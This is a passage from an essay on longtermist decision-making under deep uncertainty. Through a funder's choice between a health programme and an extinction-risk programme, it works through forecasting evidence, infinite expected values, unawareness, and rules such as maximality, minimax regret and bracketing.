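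The scores below are Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The base-rate column shows the score for predicting the true average frequency of change for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate |
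|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate as the time horizon lengthened but still beat the base rate after 25 years. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% that countries would acquire nuclear weapons within that time when they did, and 9% when they did not. Specialist knowledge made no significant difference in forecasts about borders.

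Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the period was fairly calm. The groups were small, and people spent only about a minute on each country. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 0.1, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study is good evidence that some political forecasting works over 25 years, but it could not show whether anyone can distinguish a probability of 0.501 from one of 0.499.

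The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war. On average, proliferation specialists put it at 11% over 25 years and 40% over 100 years, while the others put it at 18% and 42%. The absence of a nuclear war by 2022 is weak evidence about who was right, because even with a 5% risk every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without one. Estimating the funder's hazard rate from a short record of survival has the same problem.

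Older forecasts offer only limited help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past predictions at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few gave probabilities, and there was rarely a simple method to compare them with. A study he commissioned also had problems. It marked as wrong a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990, because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The true figure for 1990 was 58.5%.

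Muehlhauser also questions the common claim that expert forecasts are nearly worthless beyond five years. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. This modest decline from a low starting point can't simply be extrapolated to centuries, and Thorstad knows of no study that tests forecasts over such periods outside a few narrow scientific fields.

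Discussion among well-informed people does not reliably settle the matter either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and successful general forecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence, and neither group changed the other's views much.

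### Planning ahead and revising

If forecasts get worse further into the future, a planner can make a plan for the next few decades, carry out its first steps, and plan again when she knows more. This is called a *rolling plan*. Most projects that last for centuries work this way, because each generation decides whether to continue them. Planning a school system for 2900 today would achieve little, since people living in 2800 can do it better.

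The benefit of revising can be very large. At *p* = 0.51, giving to the risk programme now is worth 20,000 lives. Suppose the funder keeps the money for ten years and learns whether the programme helps or harms. If it harms, the money goes to the health programme. If it helps, the funder pays for it then, but the delay has reduced its effect by a tenth. The expected value of waiting is 0.51 × 900,000 + 0.49 × 2,000, or about 460,000 lives. If the funder learns nothing in those ten years, the delayed grant is worth 18,000. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of learning the answer is above about 0.5%. Even to meet this low threshold, the funder needs some idea of what evidence could settle the question, because waiting alone won't produce it.

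Rolling plans fail when a choice removes the chance to revise. Suppose a society produces 100 units of value a year and has a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction. A new technology would raise production to 105 units a year and add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. Over ten years, the society can expect about 1,044 units with the technology and 1,000 without it. A planner who counts only the next ten years will adopt it, and will make the same choice every decade for as long as anyone survives. Over the whole future, the expected total is about 95,000 units (105/0.0011) with the technology and a million (100/0.0001) without it. The society can't correct the mistake after seeing the result, because extinction leaves nobody to revise the plan.

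The planner can avoid this without forecasting the next 10,000 years, because a rough lower limit on the value of surviving is enough to decide. In one decade the technology adds about 45 units and lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. She should reject it if reaching the end of the decade alive is worth more than about 4,500 units, which is 45 years of ordinary production.

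Delay can also have irreversible effects. If an asteroid will arrive in 25 years and a deflection mission takes 20 to prepare, another decade of study leaves too little time for the mission. Political changes are harder to judge because each step may look reversible at the time. A parliament may grant a government emergency powers for ten years and plan to review them at the end, but the review is only useful if parliament can still refuse to renew them.

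## Allowing for outcomes nobody has listed

A planner who revises her plan every ten years can respond to what she has learned, but each version covers only the outcomes she has thought of. Some critics think the expected value of the far future is mathematically undefined. Others accept that it may be defined but think we have no grounds for estimating it, or even for saying whether a grant raises or lowers it, because we have not thought of most of the outcomes that matter.

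### Infinitely many futures

The computer scientist Vaden Masrani argues that the number of possible futures is infinite, since someone might shout "one" tomorrow, or "two", or "three", and so on. He compares the futures to an endless row of balls, alternately white and black. Half seem to be black, but because neither colour runs out, someone could rearrange the same balls to put two blacks after every white, and then two thirds would seem to be black. On his argument, the share of futures that end in extinction would be just as arbitrary, so it couldn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate an expected value.

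The balls show that counting can't supply the probabilities when a set is infinite, but the set can still have them. Suppose the chance that someone shouts the number *n* is 1/2^n. These chances add up to 1, and the chance of an even number is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The order of the terms makes no difference, because they are all positive. An endless list only rules out *equal* probabilities, which would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero.

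Masrani (2021), in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, answers critics from an online forum for effective altruists. Max Daniel had objected that the argument would also forbid assigning probabilities to the number of guests at a Christmas party. Elliott Thornley made the same point about rolling a die, since someone might shout any number while it is in the air. In practice, a host groups possible evenings by the number of guests, just as the funder groups futures by whether humanity survives.

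Another critic noted that the difficulty would disappear if we knew that the accessible universe was finite and would last for a limited time. If space and time also had smallest units, there would be only finitely many possible histories. Most numbers would take too long to shout, since a person shouting one digit a second would get through only 10^17 digits in 3 billion years. Masrani replies that physical limits come in later, when we give probability zero to the futures that break them. But those futures would then add nothing to the sum, which would have only finitely many nonzero terms.

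He also quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes's warnings about infinite sets. But Jaynes allowed infinite sets that are well-behaved limits of finite ones, and the shouted numbers with probabilities of 1/2^n are such a limit.

Masrani treats a probability as an assumption people make because it is useful. One in six is a useful assumption for a die rolled on a hard table, but other numbers might be better for a die dropped in sand. He grants that longtermists may assume probabilities for the far future, but says they must defend them with data or a physical theory. This demand is fair, but it would be equally fair if there were only 50 possible futures.

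### Knowledge nobody has yet

Masrani also relies on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper, which the physicist David Deutsch later took up. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. His claim about predicting knowledge is nearly true by definition, since anyone who could state next century's discoveries in detail would already have made them. Masrani points out that someone living in the year 1200 could not have conceived of the internet, let alone judged it improbable.

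This rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but we can often predict something broader. A drug company doesn't know which molecule will work, but it can estimate from past trials how many of its candidates will reach patients. Someone in 1200 could have asked whether messages would one day travel faster than a horse. Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and his conclusion applies to history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

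The funder can understand "humanity dies out" without knowing what people will discover, but whether a particular grant helps or harms may depend heavily on those discoveries. Suppose the risk programme publishes a catalogue of dangerous viruses. The catalogue will protect people if vaccines become quick and cheap to make, but endanger them if viruses become easy to make first. Popper's argument is therefore a much stronger reason for doubt about *p* than about whether extinction can have a probability.

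### When extreme outcomes carry too much weight

An expected value can fail to exist even if every outcome has a definite probability and a finite value. The standard example is the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the payoff is 2^n/*n*, which is a gain if *n* is odd and a loss if *n* is even. The player gains 2 with probability 1/2, loses 2 with probability 1/4, gains 8/3 with probability 1/8, loses 4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

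1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which approaches 0.693. But we could also add the same terms in a different order, taking two losses after every gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

The right-hand side combines each gain with the loss just after it. Each of its terms is half the matching term in the original sum, so the total is now 0.347. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so we can get any total we like by choosing a suitable order. A gamble's outcomes have no natural order, so none of these totals is its expected value.

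The problem also affects other choices. Masrani quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan's example of choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If there is any chance, however tiny, that the Pasadena game will follow the pizza, the expected value of ordering pizza is also undefined.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) thinks people can reasonably resist this example, because we may know that nobody will play such a game. He therefore offers a model of the distant future that is harder to dismiss. In this model, civilisation spreads to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another, after which no single catastrophe can reach them all. Each isolated settlement has some chance per year of founding another and some chance of dying out. The total value is proportional to the number of years that all the settlements last, and life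 in them is equally likely to be good or bad on average.

Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one he calls the Aquila game. For large values *v*, its probability density falls in proportion to 1/*v*^1.5. Multiplying this by *v* gives 1/√*v*, and the sum of 1/√*v* up to a limit *V* grows in proportion to √*V*. Raising the limit from 10,000 to a million makes the sum about ten times larger, and it never levels off. The losses grow in the same way, so the expected value would be infinity minus infinity.

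The model gives a total that is certain to be finite but has no expected value only if settlements die out and found new ones at exactly equal rates. If they die out faster than they found new ones, the expected total is finite. It is 1/*g* years for each starting settlement, where *g* is the yearly death rate minus the yearly founding rate. If they found new ones faster, they may never die out, which would make the total infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite totals aside. But uncertainty about the rates restores his conclusion. If *g* is equally likely to be anything between zero and 0.1%, the average of 1/*g* is infinite.

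#### Trimming both ends

Wilkinson proposes a rule called Invariant Value Theory. We line up a gamble's possible values from worst to best, leave out an equal share of the probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. If the result approaches a fixed number as we make the omitted shares smaller and smaller, that number is the gamble's value.

Suppose a coin decides whether the future is good or bad, and further tosses decide by how much: 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The ordinary expected value doesn't exist. But if we leave out the best and worst 1%, or only the best and worst millionth, the remaining gains and losses cancel exactly, so the gamble is worth zero. If the health programme adds 2,000 lives to every outcome, the trimmed total is 1,960 with 1% missing at each end and 1,999.996 with a millionth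 missing. The total approaches 2,000 as we leave out less, so this method correctly values the programme at 2,000 lives.

To compare options that have no such value on their own, Wilkinson matches their outcomes by rank (median with median, and so on) and trims the differences in the same way.

Wilkinson argues that both ends should shrink at the same speed because only this choice always values a symmetrical gamble at its midpoint. His rule also violates a principle called Independence, which says that if A is better than B, a half chance of A should be better than a half chance of B when the other half is the same in both gambles. He points to proofs that any rule satisfying Independence must violate some other plausible condition.

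Under the rule, the risk programme is also better for the funder whenever *p*, the chance that the future is good, is above one half, even if the health programme would save everyone alive. Suppose *p* is 60% in the coin example. If we count sizes only up to 2^n, the future's expected value is 0.6*n* − 0.4*n* = 0.2*n* lives, which grows without limit as *n* rises. A one-in-10-million increase in the chance of reaching that future is worth more than 2,000 lives once *n* exceeds 100 billion. With no limit on *n*, the increase is worth more than any finite number of lives.

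Wilkinson expects any faithful extension of expected value to have this implication. The implication is a good reason to question the unlimited futures behind it. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, while the coin example requires futures with 2^100,000,000,000 lives to change the result.

The funder could count extreme outcomes at less than their full size. For instance, using the cube root of value makes the sum for the Aquila game finite. Wilkinson discusses this kind of risk sensitivity but prefers to avoid it. Another option is to cap the number of lives, as the funder does at 10^13. With a cap, the expected value always exists, but its size depends on the cap. At *p* = 0.51, the risk programme is worth 20 lives with a cap of 10^10 and 20 million with a cap of 10^16. Any doubt about whether the cap is real also brings the original problem back.

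### Reasons on both sides

The funder's example has finite stakes, so the remaining difficulty is *p*. Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. Helping the old lady across the road is a case of *simple* cluelessness, because the evidence about its remote effects is symmetrical, so those effects cancel in the expected value.

In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Saving children's lives, for example, may change the size of the population. More people could mean more scientists, or more pressure on the climate, and it is hard to say which matters more for the far future.

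One response to complex cluelessness is to use *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence allows any *p* from 0.45 to 0.6. The risk programme's expected value then ranges from −100,000 to +200,000 lives. The range means only that the evidence doesn't narrow the value to one number. It doesn't imply that every number is equally likely, and its midpoint has no special status.

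| Values of *p* the evidence allows | Value of the risk programme, in lives | Compared with saving 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.6 | −100,000 to 200,000 | No ranking |
| 0.5005 to 0.502 | 1,000 to 4,000 | No ranking |
| 0.51 to 0.6 | 20,000 to 200,000 | Risk programme better |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −200,000 to 0 | Health programme better |

The width of a range doesn't by itself determine whether it allows a ranking. The endpoints are partly arbitrary too, but replacing 0.45 with 0.44 doesn't change the comparison, while replacing a single estimate of 0.502 with 0.5 reverses it.

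Having no ranking is different from a tie. If *p* were exactly 0.501, the two programmes would be equally good, and saving one more life would make the health programme the better of the two. If *p* is instead a range from 0.45 to 0.6, the health programme could save another 1,000 lives and the two would still have no ranking.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

*Unawareness* means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or having too coarse an idea of them to value them. In the forum post *Cluelessness* (not Greaves's paper of the same title), DiGiovanni (2026) argues that unawareness makes the total effects of our actions impossible to rank. The argument concerns only preferences based on an impartial comparison of all an action's possible consequences, and it has three premises.

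According to the *normative* premise, we can justify such a preference for A over B only if we have some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. A good rule of thumb isn't enough unless we can explain why it tends to favour options with better consequences.

Some philosophers reply that certain actions are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that we can't simply see which action has the better total consequences, because this depends on an extremely complicated set of effects. That seems right, since saving 2,000 people is obviously good for those people, but its effect on everyone who will ever live is much less obvious.

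The *conceptual* premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rank A above B, below B or equal to it. DiGiovanni counts our understanding as too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This premise rules out both a precise expected value for each action and the weaker idea that we should always go with our best guess.

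Defenders of best guesses often say that our judgements are at least slightly better than chance. That would be enough for the funder. If the funder's judgement that a programme helps is right 50.2% of the time, then *p* is 0.502, which is above the break-even point. The track record of political forecasters offers some support for trusting such judgements. But DiGiovanni points out that we have no direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences track the truth, and that they may reflect biases in which possibilities occur to us. We would need about 250,000 resolved cases to distinguish a judge who is right 50.2% of the time from one who is guessing, by a margin of two standard errors, and nobody has even one case in which we know all the effects on the far future.

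The *empirical* premise is that unawareness makes our understanding this coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our intuitions about everyday choices because we understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar situations. We have neither advantage when dealing with superintelligent machines or civilisations spread through space. People who try to improve the far future have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with imagined longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force without ever considering the benefits of science.

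If all three premises are true, we can't justify preferring one action to another on the basis of their total consequences. Honesty and compassion, for example, can still give us reasons to act, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

The empirical premise is probably the weakest if it is meant to cover every pair of actions. Suppose an asteroid will certainly kill everyone unless we deflect it, and we assume, as the funder does, that human survival is good. Deflection raises the chance of survival from zero to nearly one, and no plausible side effect is that large. DiGiovanni could question whether survival is good, since we are also unaware of much that bears on the value of the future. But if we grant the funder's assumption, we can rank deflection above doing nothing despite our unawareness. The premise is much more convincing for the risk programme, because an unlisted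 side effect that changed the risk of extinction by more than one in 10 million would outweigh everything on the funder's list.

### Three attempts to value the unknown

Greaves and MacAskill think unawareness resembles ordinary uncertainty. Dividing an outcome more finely might change the expected value, but so might new information, and neither possibility makes today's decision irrational. DiGiovanni replies that we can specify the outcomes we are trading off under ordinary uncertainty but not under unawareness.

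An average over unlisted outcomes is a sound basis for a decision if there is evidence about the average itself. An insurer doesn't list every way a house can burn down, but knows the average claim from past fires. The funder can't estimate an average this way, because nobody has records of how small changes to the world affected its chances of extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider adding a *catch-all* to the model, a single entry that stands for all unlisted outcomes. Suppose the funder's listed effects give *p* = 0.6, or 200,000 lives, and the funder assigns a 10% probability to the catch-all. The listed effects then contribute 0.9 × 200,000 = 180,000 lives. If the programme is worth *x* lives when something unlisted happens, its total value is 180,000 + 0.1*x*. This is less than the health programme's 2,000 if *x* is below −1.78 million, a loss equivalent to raising the risk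 of extinction by about 1.8 in 10 million.

With a catch-all, the funder can work out how bad the unlisted effects would have to be to reverse the ranking, but not whether they are that bad. The funder could look at how often earlier projects had unforeseen harms, though nobody has seen any project's full effect on the far future. The surprises people have noticed may also be a biased sample. DiGiovanni suggests, for example, that people are more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting.

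DiGiovanni denies that we can generally set *x* to zero on the grounds that unknown good and bad effects should cancel, because not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that both directions are equally likely. Discovering a new consequence should also change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry between good and bad effects. The cancellation argument does work for the "butterfly effects" that change who is born, because they are a case of simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill making the argument about these effects.

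A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be.

The point about later discoveries is weaker than it seems. Suppose a coin may be biased either way, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 1/2. After it, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 if the coin landed heads and 1/3 if tails. We know in advance that the toss will break the symmetry, but 1/2 is still the right probability now.

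The better objection to cancellation is that the funder's evidence isn't symmetrical. The funder has some reason to expect the programme to help, because its staff are trying to reduce the risk. But some earlier attempts to make dangerous technologies safer may have sped up their development, which is a reason to expect harm. These reasons are of different kinds and need not be equally strong.

### What more computing would cure

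We can separate the funder's kinds of ignorance by imagining an infinitely fast computer with no new evidence about the world. If the funder has a complete model but can't work out *p* because the scenarios branch too many times, the computer will calculate it. If the range from 0.45 to 0.6 comes from disagreement about whether a catalogue of viruses would help defenders more than attackers, the computer will return the same range.

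Unlisted outcomes fall partly between these cases. Sometimes a person, or perhaps an AI system, can find a missing outcome just by thinking. For example, someone could realise without an experiment that terrorists might read the catalogue. But estimating how likely they are to use it requires evidence, and finding dangers that depend on undiscovered science may require it too. A longer list can also widen the range for *p* if the new outcomes point in different directions.

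Near-term programmes have unlisted effects too. If, on the evidence, the health programme's net effect could be to raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to one in a billion, that effect is worth anywhere from −10,000 to +10,000 lives. The programme's total then ranges from −8,000 to 12,000 lives, and the funder can't say it is better than doing nothing. A critic who dismisses the risk programme because of its unknown effects has to explain why the health programme's unknown effects don't count.

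The funder should compare the two programmes under each possible set of assumptions, because it can sometimes rank them even when their ranges of value overlap. Suppose *p* is 0.6 but the number of future lives could be anything from 10^12 to 10^14. The risk programme is then worth between 20,000 and 2 million lives. A programme half as effective is worth between 10,000 and 1 million. The ranges overlap, but the risk programme is twice as good whatever the number of future lives. The same reasoning applies to an unlisted effect, provided the funder has good reason to think both programmes would change it equally.

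## Choosing when expected values cannot be ranked

If the evidence is consistent with any *p* from 0.45 to 0.6, the health programme is worth 2,000 lives and the risk programme is worth anywhere from −100,000 to +200,000. The funder can't rank the two programmes by these values, but still has to decide what to do with the 10 million dollars, even if the decision is to leave it in the bank. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for this situation, and they lead to different choices in the funder's case.

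| Rule | How it works | Result for the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Reject an option only if another is at least as good under every probability assignment the evidence allows, and better under at least one | Either programme |
| Worst-case choice | Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Health (2,000 against −100,000) |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available option | Risk (102,000 against 198,000) |
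| Midpoints | Choose the option whose range has the highest midpoint | Risk (50,000 against 2,000) |
| Bracketing | Set aside the effects one is clueless about and compare the rest | Health, if only its near-term benefits can be judged |

The regret figures come from the two ends of the range. If the funder chooses the risk programme and *p* is 0.45, the health programme would have been better by 102,000 lives. If the funder chooses the health programme and *p* is 0.6, the risk programme would have been better by 198,000.

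Much of the recent argument about these rules took place in the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which the Effective Altruism Forum held in 2026 for essays responding to DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. The organisers offered 7,000 dollars in ordinary prizes and up to 50,000 dollars for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate (Tremlett and Aldred, *Announcing*, 2026). The competition received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave prizes to three essays but did not award the larger prize, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni wrote it and Clifton has worked with DiGiovanni on the same problem.

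### Comparing whole ranges

The case for maximality is that every assignment in the range fits the evidence. If one programme is better under some assignments and worse under others, the evidence doesn't show which is better, and a rule that selects one seems to add information the funder doesn't have.

But maximality can make the verdict depend on a tiny change. Suppose the lower limit for *p* were 0.5009 instead of 0.45. The risk programme would be worth between 1,800 and 200,000 lives, and the funder could still choose either programme. If slight new evidence raised the limit to 0.5011, the lowest value would be 2,200 and the funder would have to choose the risk programme.

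Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, finds such jumps implausible. He imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless someone acts. The action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it, so maximality permits doing nothing. Vinding suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the funder, this gives 48,000/150,000 = 0.32 in favour of the risk programme, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a lower limit of 0.5009, the score is already 0.998, so a little more evidence would barely change it.

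Clifton objected that comparing midpoints violates independence, because adding the same background value to both options can reverse their ranking. Suppose the evidence allows just three probability assignments. In the first, *p* is 0.6 and the expected value of the rest of the world is zero. In the other two, *p* is 0.45, and the rest of the world is expected to add a million lives in one and subtract a million in the other. None of this depends on the grant. The health programme's expected totals are 2,000, 1,002,000 and −998,000, with a midpoint of 2,000. The risk programme's are 200,000, 900,000 and −1,100,000, with a midpoint of −100,000. The health programme now ranks higher, although the background has not changed the difference between the programmes under any assignment. Vinding replies that the background may reasonably matter when we compare expectations about total outcomes,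 but that is hard to accept here because the funder's choice has no effect on the background.

The midpoint also depends heavily on limits that nobody can state precisely. If the funder's lower limit is 0.4 instead of 0.45, the midpoint for the risk programme falls to zero and the health programme ranks higher. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think the upper end of such a range is generally further from zero than the lower end. Vinding accepts that vague limits make it vague how much better one option is than another, but argues that this leaves far fewer pairs unranked than maximality does.

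Minimax regret avoids Clifton's objection because it uses only the differences between options. But an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the funder could also pay for a campaign to block other projects like the risk programme that are together one and a half times its size. The campaign would be worth 150,000 lives at *p* = 0.45 and −300,000 at *p* = 0.6. The largest regret is now 198,000 for the health programme, 250,000 for the risk programme and 500,000 for the campaign. Under minimax regret, the funder should therefore switch from the risk programme to the health programme only because the campaign, a worse option than either, is available.

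If the funder can divide the money and the effects scale with it, the minimax-regret choice is to split it between the original two programmes, with 66% going to the risk programme and 34% to the health programme. This reduces the largest regret to 67,320 lives.

Worst-case choice protects the funder against a bad result but ignores everything else. If the risk programme's range were 1,999 to 200,000, the rule would still favour the health programme, because the risk programme's worst case would be one life lower. If unlisted effects give the health programme a range of −8,000 to 12,000, the rule favours doing nothing, provided that doing nothing counts as exactly zero.

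The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. The funder would choose the risk programme if the weight on the best value were above 34%. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, object that this rule uses only the extremes, which for the far future may be astronomical suffering and flourishing across the galaxy. They think rules for imprecise probabilities generally permit almost anything, forbid almost everything, or give indefinite or implausible answers. For example, one permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one assignment, so it could permit someone clueless enough to spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work.

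### Using a coin to rule options out

In the competition's winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) argues that even maximality rules out more than it seems to. In the essay's example, a statement's probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. One action saves 100 lives if the statement is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain rescue at every probability in that range, so maximality permits all three actions. But the certain rescue is never the best of the three, and choosing it seems wrong.

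If we add a fair coin, we can choose one gamble on heads and the other on tails. When the statement has probability *x*, this saves 0.5 × 100*x* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *x*) = 50 lives in expectation, whatever *x* is. The coin toss therefore beats the certain rescue under every assignment, and maximality rules the rescue out. Thornley points out that, under standard mathematical conditions, if an action isn't best under any assignment, some random mixture of the available actions beats it. No mixture beats an action that is uniquely best under some assignment. He concludes that it is wrong to choose an action that a mixture can beat, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under some assignment.

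Clifton called this a neat argument but raised several doubts. An action can be uniquely best under one assignment and terrible under another, so being best under one is only a weak reason to choose it. His example is working for a relatively responsible AI company, which may look best on one view and terrible on another that favours pushing for a pause. Preferring the coin toss also makes the donor's preferences inconsistent over time. She prefers the toss to the certain rescue before the coin lands, but afterwards she holds just one of the gambles and no longer prefers it to the rescue.

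Clifton also doubted that people can identify the actions to avoid. Thornley had proposed comparing an action with slight variants. He argued that if reflection couldn't convince someone that giving $5 to a charity is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, then giving $5 is an action to avoid. A commenter pointed out that the $5 gift might tie with the other two, and a tie doesn't mean that any mixture beats it. Thornley agreed that the test fails. He still thinks people can ask directly whether an action could be the best available, though that question is much harder to answer.

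The result doesn't help the funder choose between the original two programmes. The health programme is uniquely best when *p* is below 0.501, and the risk programme is uniquely best when *p* is above 0.501, so Thornley's rule permits both.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Bracketing starts from the common-sense idea that people should act on the consequences they can assess. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a choice between buying malaria nets and granting wishes to sick children. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she buys nets, perhaps because saving lives increases the population. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and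 between −60 and 15 for the nets, so maximality permits either. Bracketing leaves out the effect on future generations and compares 10 with 1, which favors the nets.

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. *Bottom-up* bracketing compares the effects on each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the funder's case, that leaves the 2,000 people whom the health programme would save. *Top-down* bracketing uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear when the effects on all members are added together. For everyone now alive, the risk programme is worth between −80 and +160 lives, so the health programme is clearly better for them as a group. The health programme remains at least as good if the group grows to about 10^11 people, including future ones. The risk programme isn't clearly better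 for any group, so both versions favour the health programme.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. Suppose option A gives Ann a benefit of 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever man would get nothing under A. Whatever happens, B produces 20 in total and A produces 11. But the comparison is unclear for Ben and for Cal considered separately, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both of them and chooses A for Ann's sake. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and chooses B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version.

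*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which also shared second place, defends choosing A. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individual people, and Ann is the only one with a clear complaint about either choice. Mogensen replied that the result depends on how we identify people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. DiGiovanni found the essay's starting point convincing enough to move somewhat towards bottom-up bracketing, but doubted that it would guide many choices. Malaria nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell which matters more. Bottom-up bracketing also has a serious drawback, since anyone who chooses A knows in advance that it will do barely half as much good as B.

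*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026), another competition entry, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal theory. It describes a horizon beyond which we can't make meaningful guesses about consequences. Those consequences still matter, but they can't give us a reason to choose one action over another, so an impartial person should act on everything within the horizon. The essay compares this to assuming that nature has regularities. We can't prove this assumption, but if it's false, every attempt to understand the world will fail anyway, so we lose nothing by making it. The horizon depends on how well we understand an effect rather than on a fixed date, so it could include a well-understood effect in 200 years but might exclude an obscure one next year.

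A commenter objected that people can draw the horizon in conflicting ways. For example, reducing the consumption of animal products might be good in expectation for farmed animals but bad for wild ones, with an unclear total. Each effect seems to lie within the horizon when considered separately, so the argument needs a further reason to count one and not the other. The commenter also pointed out that doing good within a limited set of effects is a different aim from doing good on balance, so it needs its own justification.

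Under both the horizon argument and bracketing, the range from −100,000 to +200,000 gives the funder no reason to choose either programme. Under midpoint comparison, it favours the risk programme, because the upper end is further from zero. Which approach is better depends on where the limits of 0.45 and 0.6 came from. Setting the range aside discards evidence if the limits came from careful study, but very little if the funder more or less made them up.

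### Trades that leave the funder worse off

Leaving options unranked can expose a person to a *money pump*, a series of acceptable trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose the funder has chosen an improved health programme that would save 2,100 lives. This programme cannot be ranked against the risk programme, so the funder may switch to the risk programme. That cannot be ranked against the ordinary health programme, so the funder may then switch to the ordinary one, which saves 2,000 lives instead of 2,100. A funder who settled on a single value of *p* and maximised expected value would never do this, which is one argument for precise probabilities.

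The usual reply is that the funder may make each switch but doesn't have to. A funder who considers both switches together can see that they lead to a worse programme, and can refuse the second. The funder's earlier choices then limit the later ones. A funder who started with the risk programme may switch to the ordinary health programme, but one who gave up the improved health programme for the risk programme may not. That is a little odd, because both now have the same options and the same evidence. It still seems better than inventing a precise *p* to prevent a loss that the funder can avoid by remembering an earlier choice.

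A harder problem is that bracketing can recommend every trade in a series that ends with the option you started with. In the following example, each unknown effect could be anything from −10 to 10, independently of the others.

| Programme | Effect on village 1 | Effect on village 2 | Effect on village 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Unknown | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| C | Unknown | 0 | 1 |

A and B can be clearly compared only for village 1, so bracketing favours A. It favours B over C because of village 2, and C over A because of village 3. A donor who starts with A should therefore pay a small fee to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. She then has the programme she started with and less money.

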